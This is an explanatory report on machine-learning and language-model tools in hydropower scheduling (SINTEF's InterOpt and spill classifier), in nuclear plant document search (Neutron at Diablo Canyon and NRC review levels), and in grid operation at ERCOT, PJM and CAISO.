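The on-off variables take up much of the computing time. The usual shortcut is to relax them, which means letting a variable that should be 0 or 1 take any value in between. In the following example, with invented numbers, a producer has sold 115 MW for one hour and has two identical units. Each can run only between 40 and 100 MW, so the usual rule linking a unit's output *p* to its on-off variable *u* becomes

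40 × *u* ≤ *p* ≤ 100 × *u*

Unit 1 is already running. Unit 2 costs €600 to start, and the water value is €40 per MWh. The producer can also leave unit 2 off and buy the missing 15 MW from the market.

The relaxed model runs unit 1 at 100 MW and unit 2 at 15 MW, an output too low for any real turbine of this type. The model allows it because *u* = 0.15 changes the limits for unit 2 to 6 and 15 MW. It also includes only 15% of the start-up cost.

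| Plan | Cost if bought power is €70 per MWh | Cost if it is €90 per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed: unit 1 at 100 MW, unit 2 at 15 MW | €4,690, but impossible | €4,690, but impossible |
| Unit 2 on: 75 MW and 40 MW | €5,200 | €5,200 |
| Unit 2 off: 100 MW, and 15 MW bought | €5,050 | €5,350 |

The right decision changes when the price of bought power passes €80, yet the relaxed model returns 15 MW both above and below that price. Any rule based only on the 15 MW must therefore sometimes be wrong. For instance, a planner who always switches off units scheduled below half their minimum output would lose €150 in the right-hand column. SINTEF similarly describes the present compromise as a fixed rule of thumb that suppresses the worst cases without really solving them. Relaxed schedules can also break environmental rules.

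### InterOpt's proposal

InterOpt is a research project that SINTEF leads, with part of its funding from the Research Council of Norway. It runs from 2024 to 2028. It proposes to learn from past schedules and replace the rule of thumb with a prediction:

1. SHOP solves the relaxed problem, which is fast. In the example, it returns 15 MW for unit 2.
2. A learned model predicts, for every unit and hour, whether the exact mixed-integer solution would have the unit on. Researchers train it beforehand on days for which they have computed the exact solution.
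3. SHOP solves again with those decisions fixed. Unit 2 now produces either nothing or between 40 and 100 MW.

In this way of combining machine learning with optimisation, a learned model guides the solver. Fritz and colleagues leave uncertain decisions to the solver, whereas InterOpt's outline has the learned model predict every decision. This saves more time but makes the solver less able to correct the model's mistakes.

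The newest study of this approach is *An Evaluation of Neural Network Architectures for Predicting Hydro Unit Commitment Decisions* (2026), by researchers from SINTEF, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and Zhejiang University. They used an operational scheduling tool to generate data for a real Norwegian watercourse and trained several kinds of neural network to predict the on-off decisions for the next 24 and 168 hours. Every network had an F1 score above 97.35% and clearly beat the relaxed model. Convolutional networks, which look for local patterns such as the shape of a price peak, gave the most consistent results. Building the predictions into the scheduling process cut the median running time by up to 64.4%, and the value of the plans stayed close to that of the exact solution.

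An F1 score combines the share of "on" predictions that are correct with the share of actual "on" hours that the model identifies. If both are 97.35%, about one "on" prediction in 38 is wrong. How much that matters depends on which decisions are wrong. An error in an hour when the price is close to the water value costs almost nothing, while one that leaves a river below its minimum flow could make the whole schedule unusable. In Za'ter and colleagues' competition entry, a network got nearly every decision right and still produced mostly infeasible schedules. The final plans' closeness to the exact optimum is therefore better evidence for the Norwegian method than the F1 score.

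It would also help to know how much of the task is easy. For example, a unit that runs all winter is simple to predict. *Is learning for the unit commitment problem a low-hanging fruit?* (2021) reports that a deliberately naive learning method did very well on some power systems and less well on others, and argues that researchers should use it as a benchmark for more elaborate methods. For a Norwegian river, a fair baseline might be to copy the decisions from the most similar past day.

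### Learning when to switch on the spill setting

An earlier SINTEF project left the optimisation untouched and used machine learning to choose the program's settings. Kong's study concerns one that controls how SHOP represents spill, the water that runs over a full dam. With the setting on, a binary variable *δ* records whether the reservoir is overflowing. The spilled volume *s* cannot be negative and has to satisfy

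*s* ≤ *v* − *Vmax* × *δ*  and  *s* ≤ *Smax* × *δ*

where *v* is the volume of water before spilling, *Vmax* the reservoir's capacity and *Smax* the most that can spill. Take a reservoir that holds 100 million cubic metres, contains 80 million and can spill at most 20 million. If *δ* is 0, nothing spills. If *δ* is 1, *s* would have to be −20 million or less, which is impossible. But SHOP's default is to relax *δ* to save time, and with *δ* = 0.5 up to 10 million cubic metres can "spill" from a reservoir that is a fifth empty.

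The optimisation uses this loophole when it is profitable. In one of Kong's examples, prices are high for the day, a downstream plant is short of water, and stopping the plant would be expensive. The relaxed model then sends water over the upper dam, although in reality that water would stay behind it. When planners notice this, they switch the setting on and run SHOP again.

Kong trained a classifier to predict, before the first run, whether the setting would be needed. The test case had the structure of a real watercourse with 13 reservoirs, three plants, eight generators and a pump. From 11 months of prices and inflows, the researchers made 326 cases of 240 hours each, ran SHOP with the setting on and off, and labelled each case with the choice that had the better weighted score. If false spill occurred, avoiding it counted for 60% of the score, computing time for 30% and the value of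 the plan for 10%. Otherwise, computing time counted for 90%. They trained the classifier on three quarters of the cases and tested it on the remaining 82.

| Setting in the 82 test cases | Cases with false spill | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Always off (the default) | 30 | not given |
| Always on | 0 | 35,114 seconds |
| Chosen by the classifier | 0 | 19,303 seconds |

The classifier made seven mistakes, but none resulted in false spill. Using it avoided 72.61 million cubic metres of false spill and took 45% less time than leaving the setting on. With the setting always on, a run took about seven minutes on average. That is tolerable once a day, but a planner comparing 30 price scenarios one after another would wait three and a half hours.

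The perfect score probably overstates how well the method works. To get 326 ten-day cases out of 11 months, the researchers must have started them about a day apart, so each case shares roughly nine days with the next. Unless they kept neighbouring cases together when splitting the data, the training data contained near-copies of many test cases. Eleven months also include each season at most once. SINTEF's summary of the whole project reports more varied results. Four of the six industrial partners wanted to avoid false spill, and the predicted settings prevented between 25% and 100% of it.

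### Learning which bidding strategy to use

Producers bid in the day-ahead market before they know the price or the inflow. *A gradient boosting approach for optimal selection of bidding strategies* examines a producer with two bidding methods. One runs SHOP on a single forecast and offers a fixed volume for each hour. The other uses many price and inflow scenarios to produce bid curves, which offer more power at higher prices. The scenario method takes much more computing and isn't always better. For 2 July 2017, it earned €138 less than perfect foresight would have, while the single-forecast method earned €69 less.

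The researchers trained decision trees on data from a river system in south-western Norway to predict which of the two methods would work better each day. The results covered 2016 to 2018 and came partly from simulations. The inputs were things a planner would look at, such as the water value, how full the reservoirs were and how far inflow was from normal.

When the researchers mixed all three years at random and held some days back for testing, the model chose correctly 62% of the time. Its losses were 3% lower than if the producer had used the scenario method every day, and it would have avoided almost 40% of the heavy computations. Expanding the inputs from eight to 113 variables and then pruning them to ten raised accuracy by one percentage point. When the model was trained on 2016 and 2017 and tested on 2018, accuracy fell to 56%, which the researchers call barely better than guessing.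 A recurrent neural network, which is designed for sequences, reached 57% on the same test and would have lost more money than always using the scenario method.

The test on an unseen year is closer to what a producer would face. Even there, the model used information a producer would not have until the year ended, because the researchers rescaled each year's inputs using the whole year's data. They suggest a rolling 365-day average for real use and advise producers to run such a model alongside existing systems for at least a year before relying on it.

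Part of the difficulty is that the right answer depends on the next day's weather and market. In unit commitment, the inputs determine the best plan, so researchers can compute as many examples as they need, including for droughts and floods that have not happened, but they cannot compute tomorrow's price in the same way. Not all of the more recent work on bidding in the region uses machine learning. Jafari Aminabadi (2025), in a thesis at the Université du Québec à Chicoutimi, an InterOpt partner, uses optimisation to build block bids, which cover several hours and which the market accepts or rejects as a whole. One part of the program generates feasible production profiles, and another picks the best combination across price scenarios. The thesis tests the method on five plants and six reservoirs in the Orkla basin in central Norway.

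### Inflow forecasts

Forecasting dominates the research on machine learning in hydropower. Of the 23 studies that Bordin and colleagues list, about two thirds predict streamflow or inflow. Many use monthly data spanning decades, which suits seasonal planning. Very few concern the daily production schedule, and SINTEF's later projects aimed to fill this gap.

Bordin and colleagues consider it reasonable for a short-term model to treat prices and inflow as known, but they point out that wind and solar power are making prices more variable and climate change is doing the same to inflow. An inflow error matters most when a reservoir is close to a limit. A half-full reservoir can store unexpected water for use the following week, while a full one spills it. Forecasters should therefore check accuracy during snowmelt and autumn storms separately from the yearly average, which long quiet periods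 dominate.

### Where the speed-ups of 2 to 260 times come from

According to SINTEF's article, machine learning has sped up the calculation by a factor of 2 to 260 in numerical studies on large power systems, with no observed loss in quality. SINTEF's project page, *InterOpt*, makes the same claim without naming a study.

Much of the language on that page resembles *Review of Learning-Assisted Power System Optimization* (Ruan, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), which also divides the field into four categories and observes that conventional methods solve similar problems repeatedly without gaining experience. For unit commitment, the review reports a speed-up of roughly 50 times from an early neural network and two smaller figures from *Learning to Solve Large-Scale Security-Constrained Unit Commitment Problems* (Xavier, Qiu and Ahmed, 2019). It does not contain the figure of 260, so the source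 of the upper end of the range remains unclear.

| Method | Tested on | Speed-up | Quality of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned hints, solver free to overrule them | Nine large European test grids | 4.3 times on average | Guaranteed within the solver's tolerance |
| The same, plus fixing some decisions | The same grids | 10.2 times on average | No observed loss, no guarantee |
| Reinforcement learning inside a decomposition method | Test grids with 118 and about 10,000 nodes | 25 to 110 times | Up to 3% worse |
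| Neural network inside a hydropower scheduling tool | One Norwegian watercourse | Up to 2.8 times (median) | Close to the exact solution |

The first two rows are from Xavier and colleagues, and the third is from *A Reinforcement Learning Embedded Surrogate Lagrangian Relaxation Method* (2025). The last row is converted from the 64.4% reduction in the Norwegian study. It is the only row about hydropower, and its value is at the bottom of SINTEF's range.

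The larger numbers are unlikely to carry over to a Norwegian river. Xavier and colleagues' grids had 297 to 1,388 generating units and thousands of lines. One of their three techniques predicts which line limits will matter, but a producer's schedule for a single river normally has no such limits. They also trained on 300 variations of each grid in which production costs moved by at most 5% and peak demand by 7.5%. The method held up reasonably well when they shifted the data moderately, but inflow to a mountain reservoir changes far more than that between February and June. The reinforcement learning method's 3% loss would be hard to accept in an industry where, according to SINTEF, a single percentage point brings substantial returns.

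A speed-up also depends on how much of the real problem the researchers kept. In *Fast and Accurate Hydro Unit Commitment*, Regev and Brody (2026) use no machine learning and report a method almost 10,000 times faster than a commercial solver for 56 generators over 200 days. The method uses expected inflow to work out how many periods each unit can run, then schedules those periods when the remaining demand is highest. Its plans are as good as the solver's on their version of the problem, but in that version a unit is either off or at full power, reservoirs do not feed each other, and starting a unit costs nothing, so the question of what to do with 15 MW could not arise. They designed the method for grids like that of the United States, where hydropower supplies about 6% of electricity.

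### What stays with the planner

In all these designs, people still decide what to offer the market and are responsible for the schedule. They also supply the prices, inflow forecasts and environmental limits that every later step depends on. The spill classifier takes over one small task, choosing settings for SHOP. SINTEF reports that planners otherwise do this by hand, from experience or by keeping the default. InterOpt's method would take over more, because by the time the planner sees a plan, the learned model would already have determined which units run.

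The designs also differ in the effect of a wrong prediction. If the spill classifier turns the setting on unnecessarily, the run takes longer. If it wrongly leaves the setting off, the plan contains false spill, and the planner can rerun SHOP as before. Ruan and colleagues call such choices error-tolerant and recommend using machine learning for them.

A wrong on-off decision can do more damage. In the example with two units, starting unit 2 when bought power costs €70 wastes €150 without breaking any rule. Switching off the only unit that can supply a river's minimum flow could leave SHOP with no valid plan. The producer therefore has to start early enough to solve the full mixed-integer problem if necessary.

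Three Norwegian producers, ANEO, Hydro Energi and Å Energi, take part in InterOpt, along with research groups in Norway, Spain, Canada and Brazil. In the earlier project, the six industrial partners supplied between 11 months and eight years of data and received an interactive notebook for testing the method on their own rivers. SINTEF does not report any of them using learned settings or learned on-off decisions in daily scheduling. The work is still at the first of the four stages of introduction, testing on past data. Shadow mode would be an easy next step, since a producer could compare InterOpt's plan with the exact one every morning.

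## Nuclear plants: document search first, reactor control last

Staff at Diablo Canyon, California's last operating nuclear plant, already use a generative AI tool in their regular work, while the Norwegian producers are still testing on past data. The tool, Neutron, finds and summarises documents and does not operate equipment. Before a learned component could take over a safety function, it would have to pass a review designed for equipment whose failures engineers can analyse in advance.

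### What Neutron does at Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which runs the plant's two reactors, once planned to close them by 2025. The reactors supply up to 9% of California's electricity, and the state has extended their life to 2030, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California planned a nuclear exit. Now it's reconsidering* (2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has renewed the plant's federal licence, and a coalition of local groups wants the state to let it run until 2045.

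To keep its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant open, PG&E had to write long licence applications after many employees had left. In PG&E's *Nuclear*, a transcript of a conference talk, the company's Maureen Zawalick counts over 9,000 procedures and nine million records at the plant. PG&E hired Atomic Canyon, a local start-up, to make them easier to search. The start-up's search tool, Neutron, runs on eight Nvidia processors at the plant. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reports that PG&E installed it without cloud access so that internal documents would not leave the site.

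Neutron's first users could search only public regulatory documents. PG&E planned to add internal instructions and reports next, and it began a wider rollout with training sessions in July 2025. By that autumn all 1,300 workers had access, according to Business Insider's *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI* (2026). They use Neutron to look up operating and maintenance procedures, past design changes and regulatory requirements. PG&E added users and documents without giving the tool more authority.

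Zawalick calls the tool a "copilot" and not a decision-maker. A consultant to the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a state-appointed body that inspects and advises on the plant, saw a demonstration in December 2025. In KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026), he says that staff make the decisions and check that Neutron's information is correct. He saw no significant safety concern but advised the committee to review PG&E's AI plans frequently. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's founder, told The Markup that he did not want AI running his nuclear plant "right now". But executives at the plant and at Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that the tool could eventually play a more direct part in construction and operations.

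### How the search works and what it saves

A keyword search misses a record that describes the same fault in different words. Atomic Canyon therefore trained sentence-embedding models on about 53 million pages of NRC documents. Such a model turns a passage into a list of numbers, a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program does the same with the user's question and ranks passages by a score such as

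similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

where *q* is the vector of the question and *d* that of the passage. A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. A language model then writes a short summary from the passages that rank highest.

The search and the summary can each go wrong separately. Suppose an engineer asks about a valve in Unit 2, and the plant has almost identical procedures for both units. The search might score the Unit 1 passage 0.92 and the Unit 2 passage 0.91, and so put the wrong one first. Even when the search finds the right passage, the summary may leave out a condition. Lauderdale says that training on nuclear vocabulary makes fabricated answers less likely. It should certainly improve the ranking, but a summary of the right passage can still contain a mistake.

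Zawalick told Business Insider that collecting the documents for an investigation into a safety valve would once have taken a team of 12 about 180 days, and that with Neutron the same number of people could do it within 40. The comparison looks like an estimate rather than a measurement. Twelve people searching full-time for 180 working days would spend about 17,000 hours, yet Zawalick told The Markup that the whole plant spends about 15,000 hours a year on searching. The 180 days must include waiting or other work, so the saving in labour is probably smaller than the saving in time.

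Those 15,000 hours come to less than 12 hours per worker per year. Even if Neutron eliminated all of them, the time saved would equal only seven or eight full-time jobs. Faster investigations may be worth more than that. A PG&E spokesperson also told Business Insider that the tool had significantly cut search times "as of January 2025", months before the general rollout. Either the date is wrong or the statement describes a small group of early users. None of these figures measures accuracy, which matters more for safety.

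### The NRC's levels of AI and autonomy

*Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Dennis, Lalain and colleagues, 2023), written for the NRC, sets out a provisional scale. An early draft already ranked systems by how people and machines interact, according to Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022). The examples in the right-hand column below are illustrative and do not come from the NRC.

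| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no AI | No AI or autonomy in the system or process | A conventional pressure switch |
| 1: insight | AI assists people with guidance, optimisation or office processes that would not affect plant safety, security or control | Searching old regulatory filings |
| 2: collaboration | AI makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control, and a person vets them and carries them out | Advice on when to repair an emergency pump |
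| 3: operation | AI decides and acts on such matters while people supervise | A program that adjusts reactor power under an operator's eye |
| 4: full autonomy | AI operates and adapts without human intervention or oversight | A remote reactor with no operators |

A person makes the decision at both Level 1 and Level 2, but the levels differ in whether a mistake by the AI could affect safety. At Level 3, the authority to act passes to the machine, much as it does when a grid operator moves a tool from advisory to supervised automatic mode.

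Neutron fits Level 1 as long as staff use it for filings and routine searches. The level is less clear in the safety valve case, because what the team finds will influence the repair. Level 1 is still defensible there because Neutron doesn't recommend a repair, but the level depends on the worker's question as well as on the software.

In August 2026, after a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for plants across North America. NIVA answers questions from industry guidance and reports of past events at other plants, and it cites the records it used. Atomic Canyon (2026) plans to pilot a troubleshooting assistant later in the year. That product would come closer to Level 2, which is defined by recommendations such as the likely cause of a fault in safety equipment. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes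 an IEEE Spectrum report that offers to integrate AI into operations have been made for nearly all 94 US reactors and accepted for most. NIVA's role in operations is limited to looking up information. Grid operators are trying language models for similar work in their control rooms.

### How a plant changes its equipment

A US nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows how it would withstand a list of accidents. Its licence also includes technical specifications, such as how many emergency pumps must be available. The federal rule 10 CFR 50.59 determines which changes the company may make by itself. Under the version that the NRC adopted in 1999, engineers first check whether a change affects equipment or procedures as the safety analysis report describes them. If it does, they work through eight criteria, which come down to whether the change would

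- make an accident or a malfunction more than minimally more likely;
- make the consequences of either more than minimally worse;
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a result that nobody has analysed;
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold back radioactive material;
- depart from a calculation method on which the safety analysis relies.

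If every answer is no and the technical specifications stay the same, the company may go ahead. It keeps the written evaluation for inspectors and regularly sends the NRC a summary of such changes. If any answer is yes, it needs a licence amendment, so NRC staff review the change before it takes effect and the public can ask for a hearing.

Suppose a plant has two pumps, each with its own analogue controller, and its safety analysis covers the loss of one pump. The company wants to replace both controllers with one digital device. The new device may be more reliable than either old one, but a single software fault could now stop both pumps. If the analysis doesn't cover the loss of both pumps, the company needs an amendment, even though the software is conventional.

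Document search would normally need no review beyond the first check, because the safety analysis does not depend on how employees find their files. If an engineer uses Neutron to rewrite a procedure that the safety analysis report describes, the new procedure goes through the same review as one the engineer wrote alone.

### Why a learned component has trouble passing

The NRC notes that developers of traditional software write specific instructions for a task. Reviewers of a conventional shutdown program can therefore trace each instruction to a requirement, such as "trip the reactor if pressure exceeds this value". They can't do that with the millions of numbers in a neural network, so they have to rely more on testing.

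Testing alone is a slow way to prove high reliability. A run of 300 proposals without an error supports an error rate below 1%, but a developer would need about 30,000 error-free proposals to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. Real accidents are rare, so most of the test cases would have to come from simulators. Testing alone can't prove the reliability of conventional software either, but reviewers can also trace its instructions.

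Redundancy protects less against errors in a learned model than against hardware failures. Suppose a protection system has four channels and shuts the reactor down when any two signal an emergency. If each channel independently misses 1% of emergencies, the system fails only when at least three miss the same one, which happens about four times in a million. But if all four run the same learned model on nearly the same readings, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the system could miss close to 1%. Identical copies of conventional software have this weakness too, so designers often add a backup that works on a different principle.

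A learned model may also respond to an unfamiliar combination of readings in ways its developers did not foresee, which makes it hard for engineers to answer no to the question about malfunctions with new results. Each retrained version would also need its own assessment, and a model that kept learning during operation would have no fixed version to assess.

None of this is a ban. A company could apply for an amendment, or it could use a learned model to spot early signs of wear while a conventional system still handles reactor shutdown. The second option is much easier, as long as the model's errors can't interfere with the conventional system.

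### What three regulators recommend

The nuclear regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, on 5 September 2024. The NRC describes it as a set of guiding principles, so it does not bind companies. The regulators advise developers to match their precautions to the consequences of an AI failure and to how much autonomy the AI has. Developers should keep applying established safety and security engineering, consider how people will work with the system, and design the wider system to limit the effects of an AI failure. They should also manage the model throughout its life, including its data and updates, and document the case that it is safe.

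It helps to assess consequence and autonomy separately for a tool like Neutron. Its autonomy is always low, but a wrong answer about a safety valve can have far more serious consequences than one about a travel form. PG&E could, for example, require a second search by hand only for work on safety equipment.

A study for the NRC by the Southwest Research Institute followed in October 2024. The institute found fewer than 100 gaps in the existing rules and guidance, but no practical AI standards elsewhere that could fill them. It recommended writing AI-specific guides. Nuclear Engineering International describes some of the gaps. The guidance on safety-related software was adequate for AI too, though it might need a supplement. In radiation protection, companies may want to use language models for work that NRC guidance reserves for certified professionals.

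In 2023 the NRC expected licence applications involving AI within a few years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC issues strategic plan for reviewing AI in nuclear applications* (2023). Two years later, Bales and Hall (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness*, told state officials that many of the industry's uses of AI were in activities the NRC does not regulate and that regulated uses were "coming soon". The NRC held public workshops in September 2025 and September 2026. Its current web page, *Super Intelligence* (2026), was renamed because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence". The page lists a steering committee, the latest workshop and a strategic plan as achievements, but no rule or guide for AI in plants.

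### Is document search low-risk?

Lauderdale argues that it is, because a worker who can't find something with Neutron can go back to the old databases and paper files. The Markup adds that a wrong summary does not alter the document, which the worker still reads. Nuclear quality rules support this argument, since they require staff to do safety-related work from approved, current procedures. A technician who followed a chatbot's summary instead would break the plant's rules.

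The fallback works only if the worker notices that something is missing. An engineer who gets an outdated procedure, or the one for the wrong unit, has no reason to search again. The same is true of an engineer who asks about a valve's earlier failures and gets three of the four reports. The missing report might describe the fault that the repair should fix. FirstEnergy's operators made a similar mistake in 2003 when they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

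Even a search tool that misses few records can miss an important one in a large investigation. In a hypothetical case where a tool finds 95% of relevant records and an investigation depends on 20 of them, the chance of missing at least one is about 64%, assuming the misses are independent. People searching by hand miss records too, perhaps more. PG&E could compare the two methods by running Neutron on completed investigations whose relevant records it already knows. It would also have to keep some staff in practice at searching by hand.

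Tamara Kneese of Data & Society, a US research organisation, doubts that generative AI at the plant would stay limited to one narrow task, and told The Markup that PG&E's use of it deserves more scrutiny. The argument that the risk is low is reasonably strong for a search tool whose users open the original documents. It would be much weaker for a troubleshooting assistant, which is useful because it saves people from working through the evidence themselves.

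### Who answers for a wrong procedure

PG&E holds the licence, so it answers to the NRC if a worker acts on a wrong or missing document, whoever supplied the search software. In January 2024, after finding a violation of very low safety significance at Unit 1 that did not involve AI, the NRC addressed its inspection letter, *Diablo Canyon Power Plant, Unit 1* (2024), to PG&E's chief nuclear officer. Atomic Canyon might owe PG&E compensation under their contract, but PG&E cannot transfer its duties under the licence to a supplier. PG&E would also have a weak defence if it argued that an employee was supposed to check the answer, since it is responsible for its employees' training and procedures.

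Outside oversight of the tool itself is looser. As of 2025, Atomic Canyon was briefing the NRC voluntarily, and the Independent Safety Committee had first learned of the project from the media. The NRC (2026) found that Diablo Canyon operated safely in 2025 and kept it under the normal level of oversight, with thousands of hours of inspections a year. Inspectors investigating a wrong repair could trace it to the procedure the technician used. They could trace it further, to a bad search result, only if PG&E had kept a record of the question, the answer and the version of the tool.

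## Forecasting and language-model tools at North American grid operators

System operators in North America used machine-learning models to forecast demand well before they tried chatbots. They first used language models to search manuals, and later to review requests to take equipment out of service. Tools that would advise staff during an emergency are still at the research stage.

### What a demand forecast feeds in Texas

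In a briefing to its board, ERCOT (2024) lists forecasts for three horizons. One covers the next two hours in five-minute steps, a mid-term forecast covers the next seven days hour by hour, and a long-term forecast covers ten years. ERCOT forecasts each weather zone separately because a cold front can reach Dallas hours before it reaches Houston.

ERCOT produces several versions of the mid-term forecast, which determines how much generating capacity it has to secure for the next day. Its staff built some of the models using neural networks and linear regression, two more are part of the control-room software, and in June 2024 it was adding one from a vendor. For each hour, ERCOT picks the version that best fits the expected weather, according to its *Nodal Protocol Revision Request* (2019), a proposed change to the market rules.

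ERCOT sometimes chooses a forecast that is far from the average of the others. Its *NPRR Comments* (2020) responds to a group of power companies that wanted an explanation whenever this happened. The companies had money at stake, because a high forecast signals that more plants may have to run.

A simpler model can forecast better than a more complex one. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Models for ERCOT Short Term Load Forecasting*, a 2025 thesis at Virginia Tech, found that generalized additive models consistently forecast ERCOT's demand better than the alternatives, especially in summer and at peak hours. These models add up separate smooth curves, such as one for temperature and one for the hour of the day. Engineers can plot each curve and see, for example, how many megawatts an extra degree adds.

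### How ERCOT measures the error

ERCOT publishes the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of its mid-term forecast every month, for forecasts made three hours, six hours and a day ahead:

MAPE = (100 / *n*) × Σ |forecast − actual| / actual

where *n* is the number of hours. When demand is 82,000 MW, as on several hot days in June 2026, an error of 2% is 1,640 MW. A monthly average can hide a bad day. If the error is 1% on 29 days and 8% on one, the month still averages only 1.2%.

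ERCOT also publishes backcasts, which rerun the demand model with the weather that actually occurred. If the forecast missed by 3% and the backcast by 1%, most of the error came from the weather forecast, and retraining the demand model would help little.

Power stations other than wind and solar have to cover the net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) rates how far each two-day-ahead forecast could be off in the direction that would leave Texas short of power. For demand, wind or solar alone, a potential error above 3,000 MW counts as high and one below 1,500 MW as low. For net load, the limits are 4,000 and 2,000 MW. For the peak hours of 10 September 2026, ERCOT rated demand low, wind and solar medium, and net load high. These ratings are consistent because the errors can add up. If demand is 1,000 MW above its forecast and wind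 and solar are each 1,800 MW below theirs, the shortfall is 4,600 MW.

If ERCOT foresees a shortfall hours ahead, it can order more units to start. With only minutes' notice, it depends on reserves, which operators hold partly to cover forecast errors. ERCOT's white paper on machine learning lists predicting high-risk days from weather patterns as a possible future use.

### Batteries and flexible loads

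The white paper's main examples of machine learning in use are two newer forecasts. One predicts how much energy the batteries in Texas hold. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, such as cryptocurrency mines, which can cut their demand when prices rise. Every day, the program trains seven types of model on the previous 240 hours and averages their predictions. A further neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. ERCOT reports these average errors for a typical week:

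| Forecast | Whole week | 6 to 9 a.m. | 4 to 7 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in batteries | 619 MWh (6.23%) | 631 MWh (6.35%) | 429 MWh (4.32%) |
| Large flexible loads | 185 MW (6.62%) | 135 MW (4.83%) | 449 MW (16.01%) |

The forecast for flexible loads is least accurate in the late afternoon and early evening, when solar output falls and ERCOT most needs to know what these customers will do. The percentage may understate the error. Dividing each error in megawatts by its percentage gives about 2,800 MW in all three columns, so ERCOT seems to have divided by a fixed figure instead of the actual consumption in each hour. If the flexible loads had cut their consumption to 1,000 MW by 6 p.m., an error of 449 MW would be 45% of actual consumption.

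Training on ten days of data lets the models adapt quickly but leaves them without examples from other seasons. In the ERCOT presentation *Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, Butler explains that flexible loads cut back earlier in the afternoon from June to September because Texas bases part of their transmission charges on their consumption at the grid's peak in each of those months. On 1 June, the training data would contain only days in May, when this incentive was absent. Butler also presents a statistical model and notes that better price forecasts would improve the predictions.

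The white paper gives no error figures for ERCOT's main demand, wind and solar forecasts. Vendors publish comparisons, but they have an interest in the result. Enverus, a forecasting company, reports that its average error for Texas solar power in May 2026 was 1,214 MW, almost the same as ERCOT's 1,222 MW. In June, Enverus's error was 1,145 MW and ERCOT's was 1,403 MW. Enverus also reports a wind error of 1,053 MW on 17 April 2026, against 3,721 MW for ERCOT. The monthly figures are better evidence than the single day, because a vendor can choose which days to show.

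ERCOT is developing another tool to find errors in the data behind real-time prices. Its current rule-based checks are slow, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months.

### Why PJM dropped most of its trials

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) give an unusually frank account of PJM's AI trials in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*.

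| Trial | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting power exchanged with neighbouring grids | Dropped after good test results | No dedicated staff to maintain the model |
| Spotting unusual bids in a market for hedging congestion costs | No practical use | An unusual bid need not be a harmful one |
| Spotting unusual demand at points on the grid | Dropped | It showed a storm passing but not how to respond |
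| Finding new equipment in outage tickets | Left to people | Each company's tickets needed different preparation |
| Choosing which customers to disconnect in an emergency | Tests succeeded | An operator would still have to verify each plan |
| Answering questions about manuals and market rules | Promising pilot | Little effort and modest risk |

A team of volunteers that PJM set up in 2019 built the exchange forecast. Their model did very well at some connections with neighbouring grids, and PJM planned to put it into production. But the volunteers had other jobs, and nobody had time to evaluate and maintain it. PJM's first lesson is therefore that volunteers can make only limited progress with machine learning.

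Learned models need maintenance because they go out of date. During the pandemic, PJM's weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020, so a model trained on 2019 data would have forecast too much demand. A gradual decline in accuracy is harder to handle because staff must decide when it is bad enough to retrain the model or return to a backup.

Based on the two trials that looked for unusual data, PJM advised starting with the decision the output will support. In the market trial, analysts received a list of outliers but no procedure for handling them.

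The outage tickets also posed a statistical problem, because few of them concern new equipment. If only 2% did, a program that always answered "no" would be right 98% of the time but miss every ticket that concerned new equipment. PJM also worried about treating companies unequally if it prepared their tickets in different ways, and it left the task to human judgment.

The emergency trial followed a severe windstorm in 2022, when PJM told the utility American Electric Power to disconnect customers to prevent cascading failures. PJM's tools and procedures are suited to one possible failure and one overloaded element at a time, but 16 transmission elements were out and staff had to consider ten possible failures. The new method calculates how much demand to cut to relieve all the overloads together, and machine learning suggests alternative groups of local lines to disconnect. An operator could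 use a simulation to verify that a plan removes the overloads, but it would be harder to verify that a smaller cut would not be enough.

PJM's fourth lesson is to consider starting with small productivity tools, such as the chatbot it built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Staff tested it for several months on public manuals and market documents. Walter and colleagues call it imperfect but potentially very helpful, though they do not report what share of its answers were correct. Using only public documents avoided one of the main risks they describe, the leak of confidential grid data.

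They list five requirements a company should meet before it invests heavily: skilled staff, a clear purpose, good data, continuing maintenance and security. Most of the failed trials lacked staff, maintenance or a clear purpose, problems that a more accurate model would not have fixed.

### Reviewing outage requests in California

In 2025, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) began a pilot of Genie, a language-model tool from the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI), to help review requests to take lines or generators out of service. Companies must submit these requests in advance, and CAISO checks whether the grid can do without the equipment.

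Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* (2025) describes Genie as a set of agents, programs that each handle one part of the review. One agent reads the free-text notes attached to a request and flags possible discrepancies, such as a note that mentions a line when the form lists only a transformer. Another finds similar past outages, and others compile a nightly report. OATI divided the work so that CAISO could test each part separately. In July 2025 staff were testing four agents one at a time, and OATI hoped to have the tool in CAISO's outage software by December.

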